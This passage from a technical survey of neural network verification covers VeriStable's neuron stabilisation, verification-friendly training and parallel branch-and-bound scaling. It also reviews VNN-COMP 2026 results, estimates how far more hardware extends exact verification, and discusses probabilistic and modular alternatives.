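Neuron stabilisation tries to settle phases directly. Duong and colleagues added it to NeuralSAT, an earlier verifier, to create VeriStable. For selected subproblems, mainly early in the search, VeriStable writes the network and the current phase decisions as a mixed-integer problem. It selects up to 64 unstable neurons whose ranges only just extend past zero, since a small improvement could settle them. An external solver then tightens their ranges, handling several neurons in parallel. In one of their examples, this narrows a neuron's range from [−0.16, 0.9] to [0, 0.9]. The neuron must then be on, so the search never has to split it.

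Duong and colleagues tested the method on 51 difficult queries about digit classifiers, with a limit of 15 minutes each:

| Version | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 |
| With stabilisation | 6 |
| With parallel subproblems | 14 |
| With both | 38 |
| With both and restarts | 48 |

A restart begins the search again with a different order of splits but keeps the learned conflicts. The results exclude 39 similar queries that no verifier had solved, so they provide little evidence about even harder ones.

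Stabilisation solved only two more queries on its own, but 24 more when added to the parallel version. Duong and colleagues explain that stabilisation makes the search tree narrower, so each batch covers a larger share of it. A time limit can produce the same pattern even without this effect. If a query needs 20 times the limit, a fivefold speedup from stabilisation or a sixfold speedup from parallelism would not solve it in time, but the combined 30-fold speedup would.

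### Training networks that are easier to verify

A developer can also reduce the number of unstable neurons before verification starts. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adds a training penalty when neurons change phase between similar inputs. For each training image, the program searches for a nearby image that changes the neurons' behavior as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce that change. Because a phase is either on or off, it gives no gradient to follow, so the penalty compares the neurons' sums before the ReLU.

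The resulting networks were up to 450% faster to verify. Matching that speedup with hardware would take about five times as many machines for every query, whereas the developer does the extra training only once.

Liu and colleagues report that their networks keep their accuracy, but warn that a stricter penalty can reduce it. If every neuron were stable throughout a region, the network would be a linear function there, which would limit what it can learn. They therefore apply a weaker penalty to wide layers, which extract the more complex features. They also note that certified training takes a long time and can have unstable gradients.

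Retraining doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing network, because it produces a different network, and a proof about the new one doesn't apply to the original.

### Combining tighter bounds with many workers

Tighter bounds and extra machines can be used together, and VeriStable's results show that the combination can work very well. But as the number of workers grows, a tighter bound can save less time or even increase the total time.

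Consider again the full tree with 21 levels, in which each subproblem takes 0.1 seconds. Suppose that a tighter bound settles five neurons at the root, which removes five levels and divides the number of subproblems by 32, but makes each subproblem take 0.4 seconds:

| Workers | Original bound | Tighter bound | Gain from tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3 hours | 7.3 hours | 8.0 |
| 1,024 | 206 s | 29 s | 7.0 |
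| 65,536 | 4.7 s | 6.4 s | 0.7 |
| 1,048,576 | 2.1 s | 6.4 s | 0.3 |

The tighter bound cuts the total work by a factor of eight, and the running time falls accordingly when there are few workers. With a very large number of workers, the running time depends on the critical path instead. Tightening shortens this path from 21 subproblems to 16 but makes each one four times slower, so the path takes about three times as long. Tightening therefore remains useful as long as there are many more subproblems than workers, as in most hard searches. A GPU with room for tens of thousands of subproblems can run short of them on a moderately hard query, especially after tightening removes most of the tree.

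How well a method combines with parallel search also depends on which hardware it uses, which steps have to wait and how much memory it takes:

| Method | Hardware | Steps that have to wait | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed clipping | GPU | Few, since it updates all layers at once | Saved inequalities and a smaller box for each subproblem |
| Complete clipping | GPU | Conditions, one after another | Grows with batch size × widest layer × conditions |
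| Full update of intermediate bounds | GPU | Layers, in order | Large coefficient matrices for each subproblem |
| Cuts from closed subproblems | GPU | Repeated attempts to shorten a conflict | One multiplier per cut for each subproblem |
| Inequalities that link neurons | Processor cores | Up to ten rounds before the first split | Little |
| Neuron stabilisation | Processor cores for the solver | The solver, before the GPU can bound the subproblem | Little on the GPU |

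Relaxed clipping is the easiest to combine with a large batch. Complete clipping also runs well on a GPU, but it can use so much memory that the verifier has to process fewer subproblems at once. For an image classifier with 200 labels, the verifier normally bounds all 199 wrong labels together, but the current program for cuts handles them one at a time, which Zhou and colleagues say adds significant overhead.

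Methods that rely on a solver can't easily be fixed by moving it to the GPU. Zhou and colleagues tried PDLP, a Google solver suited to GPUs, stopping it after ten iterations to save time, and it failed to return a valid bound in 48% of cases. PDLP is designed for one huge linear program, but a verifier needs to solve millions of small ones.

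## Can more hardware bring much larger networks within reach?

The winner of the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, solved every query about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It failed on more than a third of the queries about vision transformers, which classify images using the same attention mechanism as language models, although these had only about 70,000 parameters each. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to what an exact verifier can handle. It matters more whether the proof needs a search or only a single bound, because extra hardware increases the feasible network size far more when a single bound is enough.

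### What one machine can verify

Ladner and colleagues let each team choose one of three cloud machines that cost the same: one with 8 virtual cores and a GPU with 16 GB of memory, one with 32 cores and a GPU with 24 GB, and one with 64 cores and no GPU. The rules cap the combined time limits of the queries in a benchmark (a set of related queries) at six hours, with a few exceptions in practice, so most queries get a few minutes at most. The results therefore show what one GPU can do in a short time but provide no evidence about clusters.

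α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. These are some of its results:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average limit per query | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 600 s | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 88.5% |
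| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 s | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 61.5% |

No benchmark remains mostly unsolved, but all 36 solved queries in the traffic-sign benchmark have counterexamples. No team proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1.

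The vision transformers account for 77 of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN did not solve. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, usually in about a second. However, the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had removed the queries for which an attack found a counterexample, and it warns that the benchmark may therefore not expose a verifier that "proves" false properties. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

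These percentages don't apply to randomly chosen images either. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, the team also removed queries that a basic bound could already prove.

α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. All four ran on the machine with the 24 GB GPU. A year earlier, the field was smaller, with seven ranked tools and 16 main benchmarks instead of thirteen and 24. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second, both on GPU machines. PyRAT came third on the 64-core machine without a GPU, ahead of two tools that had one.

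The tools differed in their methods as well as their hardware, so PyRAT's 2025 result doesn't mean that 64 cores are as good as a GPU. The scoring probably helped PyRAT, because every benchmark counts equally and a proof found just before the time limit earns as many points as an instant one. PyRAT could also handle small networks by splitting the input region, which doesn't need a GPU. In 2026, its team switched to a GPU machine and came third again, while the best tool without a GPU came ninth.

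### Large networks that need no search

Some of the largest networks in the literature were verified using only a root bound. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021) reported that GPUPoly, an incomplete verifier that never splits a query, proved the robustness of a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds.

GPUPoly is fast partly because each neuron in a convolutional network depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron depends on 18 of the 50 neurons one layer back and 32 of the 72 neurons two layers back. GPUPoly packs only the coefficients for those neurons into a small matrix. Verifiers built on standard GPU libraries also stored the zero coefficients for the other neurons, and ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons.

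The number of operations grows as n²N³ for a network of n fully connected layers with N neurons each. A thousand times more computing power can therefore handle layers ten times as wide, or about 32 times as many layers, if the work can be split efficiently across processors and there is enough memory. The same increase lets a branch-and-bound search handle only 72 more unstable neurons if each one enlarges the tree by 10%.

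The 2026 competition included a rough test of how far root bounds go. Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that looks for a counterexample, then computes bounds without splitting, and gives up if they are too loose. Running without a GPU, it proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The share varied widely:

| Benchmark | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
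|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers, up to 1.5 million parameters | 120 | 121 |
| Sentence classifiers, 4,000 parameters | 161 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | 54 | 139 |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 3.6 million parameters | 0 | 139 |

Branch-and-bound was almost unnecessary for the malware classifiers, but it was essential for most ACAS Xu properties, although those networks are far smaller. (On TinyImageNet, the lack of a GPU may also have held SuperSimple back.)

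Vorobyov and Ilyushin found a similar reversal with two residual networks trained on CIFAR-100. They proved the query about the larger network at the root, after tuning the slopes but before any split. The query about the smaller network was still open when the test ended, after five rounds and 130 subproblems. They describe the larger network's result as complete verification. The proof is valid, but it did not use the branch-and-bound part of the verifier.

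Small input regions probably explain much of the success in verifying VGGNet16, the competition's largest network. Its queries allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each, most likely with little or no search, while the other three took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds each.

A proof at the root does not show how quickly the tree would grow if the bound were slightly too loose. The toy network needs one subproblem for y ≤ 0.7, three for y ≤ 0.6 and five for y ≤ 0.4. In a large network, a slightly bigger perturbation can turn a query that needs no search into one that times out. A verifier can therefore prove easy properties of a network with a million neurons and still fail on harder properties of a network with a few thousand.

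### What more hardware would buy when a search is needed

Estimating the benefit of extra hardware requires both subproblem counts and running times. De Palma and colleagues' 2021 experiments provide both, while the competition report gives only times, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin give counts and memory but no times. For an image classifier with 6,244 ReLUs, De Palma and colleagues' verifier needed an average of 43,953 subproblems and 230 seconds per query on one GPU.

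The following extrapolation keeps the 230-second deadline and makes three assumptions:

- A tenth of the ReLUs, about 624, are unstable, and the share stays the same in a larger network.
- Each additional unstable neuron multiplies the number of subproblems by a constant b.
- Extra GPUs work as efficiently as the first.

If the tree had grown at a constant rate from the first unstable neuron, 43,953 subproblems would imply b ≈ 1.017. The next neurons may enlarge the tree by more or less, so the table also includes b = 1.01 and b = 1.05. Each cell gives two figures for the increase in network size that the extra hardware allows. The first assumes that the time per subproblem stays constant. The second assumes that it grows with the square of the network's size, as the number of weights does when fully connected layers get wider.

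| Growth rate b | 10 times more hardware | 1,000 times more | 1,000,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 37% / 29% | 111% / 90% | 222% / 188% |
| 1.017 | 22% / 18% | 65% / 56% | 129% / 115% |
| 1.05 | 8% / 7% | 23% / 21% | 45% / 43% |

At the middle rate, a thousand GPUs could verify a network a little over one and a half times as large. One GPU could do the same by running for 64 hours instead of 230 seconds. Even a million GPUs could not verify a network much larger than twice the original size.

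Total running time rises mainly because the number of subproblems grows exponentially with the size of the network. The time per subproblem also rises, but only polynomially, so it makes little difference.

Limited memory reduces the gain further if it forces the GPUs to use smaller batches. Deng and colleagues' batches shrank from hundreds of subproblems to five on a network seven to ten times as large. If small batches made each GPU ten times slower, a thousand GPUs would do the work of a hundred, and the gain at the middle rate would fall from 56% to 37%. Idle workers would have the same effect, and the flattening curve in the cloud test with up to 1,000 workers suggests such losses are realistic.

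A network ten times as large, with about 62,000 ReLUs, is far out of reach at any of these rates. Even at b = 1.01 and a constant time per subproblem, verifying it would take about 2 × 10²⁴ times more hardware. A million times more hardware would be enough only if b were at most 1.0025.

That threshold is not unrealistically low, since the certified residual network in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments had 107,496 ReLUs and an implied growth rate of about 1.002. This rate is an average over many easy queries, so it probably understates the growth on hard ones. Still, a very large cluster could verify networks ten times as large at a growth rate of 1.002, but only about twice as large at 1.017.

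The assumed share of unstable neurons matters less. If the growth rate is calculated from the original number of subproblems, N, the share cancels out, and k times as much hardware lets the network grow by log k / log N. With N = 43,953 and k = 1,000, the network can grow by 65% whether 1% or 50% of the ReLUs are unstable. But if the share rises as networks get larger, the gain shrinks.

### Why no published curve settles the growth rate

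Fitting b takes subproblem counts from similar networks with different numbers of unstable neurons. The closest comparison in the competition report comes from Kaulen. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 queries for each of six networks with certified training, using a limit of 1,000 seconds. The networks come in pairs with the same number of layers but different widths:

| Training data and perturbation | Time-outs, standard width | Time-outs, wider network |
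|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Widening the network more than doubled the time-outs in one case and left them unchanged in another, so the effect of size depends heavily on training. The networks trained for the larger CIFAR-10 perturbation classify only about 57% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with about 84% for the others. The less accurate networks may be easier to verify partly because they have learned simpler functions. The time-out rates can't be converted into growth rates, because a query that times out could need twice the work or a trillion times the work.

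ReluSplitter, an existing tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, could help produce a better curve. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. Adding these neurons in steps and counting the subproblems each time would separate the effect of instability from the effect of changes in what the network has learned. The competition used ReluSplitter only to make harder queries, and α,β-CROWN solved all 120 in that benchmark. Artificially added neurons may behave differently from those in a network that is larger because it has learned more.

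### The case for extending exact methods

Vorobyov and Ilyushin regard GPU memory as the practical limit on verification and argue that methods from large-scale training can help overcome it. Their program for sharding weights took only about 100 lines of Python, and they propose testing four and eight GPUs instead of two.

The argument for more hardware is most convincing when even the root bound doesn't fit on one GPU. Sharding can then make it possible to compute the bound, and the extra hardware needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network. If the query needs a search, more memory lets the verifier process more subproblems at once, but the size of network it can handle still grows only logarithmically with the hardware.

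Training networks to be easier to verify could reduce the growth rate itself. Kaulen supports this approach but warns that exact verification has become a bottleneck. In his tests, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out. He argues that better training has limited practical value if proving the resulting guarantees takes too much computing.

The time-outs can even make it unclear which network is more robust. For the smaller CIFAR-10 perturbation, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of images for the standard network and 60.28% for the wider one. If every image that timed out were provably robust, the wider network would lead with 74.61% to the standard network's 72.62%.

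Extra machines are well suited to this backlog because the networks stay the same size and the queries are independent. A thousand GPUs could give each of the 2,994 queries another three days of GPU time in about nine days. It is unknown how many proofs this would produce, but each would settle a property of an existing network.

Kaulen's benchmark for 2026 consists of 60 of these queries, 18 of which had timed out in his own tests. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 with an average limit of six minutes, Vibecheck solved 33, and no other tool solved more than 20.

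Better algorithms are another way to lower the growth rate, and AI may speed up their development. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used Claude Code, a programming assistant, to build Vibecheck in two months, and it scored 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN. Much of it combines known methods, including bound propagation, mixed-integer solving and a GPU-based search. If AI can also find tighter bounds or better splits, better software could extend exact verification more than added hardware does. At the rates in the table, reducing b from 1.017 to 1.01 would add more to the feasible network size than increasing the hardware from 10 to 100 times the original.

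### The case for other guarantees

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* argued in 2021 that exact verifiers required too much computation for the networks it considered. It said that the more precise incomplete verifiers reached about 100,000 neurons, while faster ones handled larger networks but lost so much precision that they often failed to prove robustness. The paper's own incomplete verifier, GPUPoly, was designed to keep the precision and scale to a million neurons, but it leaves some true properties unproved.

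The limit on the number of neurons has not moved far. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that leading verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for some properties, such as robustness, but that going beyond a few million remains a challenge.

Their own experiments test a stricter kind of verification, which proves properties of the code that runs the network, including its rounding errors. They tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and wrong ones on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The size limit for exact guarantees about deployed code is therefore much lower than the competition results suggest.

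Verifiers can avoid the search altogether by settling for a probabilistic guarantee. NNV's developers use conformal prediction for this and say it scales better to large networks and inputs. In its simplest form, the method draws 999 random inputs and records how close each one comes to violating the property. If the next input comes from the same distribution, the chance that it comes closer than all 999 is at most 1 in 1,000. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the total computation grows only as fast as the computation needed to run the network.

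This kind of guarantee suits random sensor noise better than an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random and may find the one in a trillion that breaks the property. Sampling cannot prove that no such input exists. SobolBox, a competition entry that searches from sampled inputs, can declare a property true if it finds no violation, but its developer acknowledges that these verdicts are not proofs.

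Modular verification divides the network or system into parts. Hai Duong and colleagues, who develop NeuralSAT, published a method in 2026 based on assume-guarantee reasoning. Such reasoning generally first proves that the outputs of one part stay within a certain set, then proves that the next part behaves correctly for every input in that set. If each half of a network needs 43,953 subproblems, the two proofs take about 88,000 in total. Verifying the whole network at once would take about 1.9 billion if its tree grew as the product of the two.

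Choosing the set between the parts is difficult. If the set is small, it may be impossible to prove that the first part's outputs stay within it, while a large set may include values that never occur but for which the second part is unsafe. The method can then fail even though the whole network is safe.

Without such a division, exact methods would have to scale much further to verify language models. The α,β-CROWN team shrank the competition's vision transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times their size. In their competition benchmark, Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and colleagues instead verify a small classifier that could screen the inputs to a larger language system.

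A network much larger than the classifier first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Casadio and colleagues generate rewordings that keep the sentence's meaning and draw the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 queries within the limit of 20 seconds per query. But the proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and don't guarantee that the larger network will place a new rewording inside the box.
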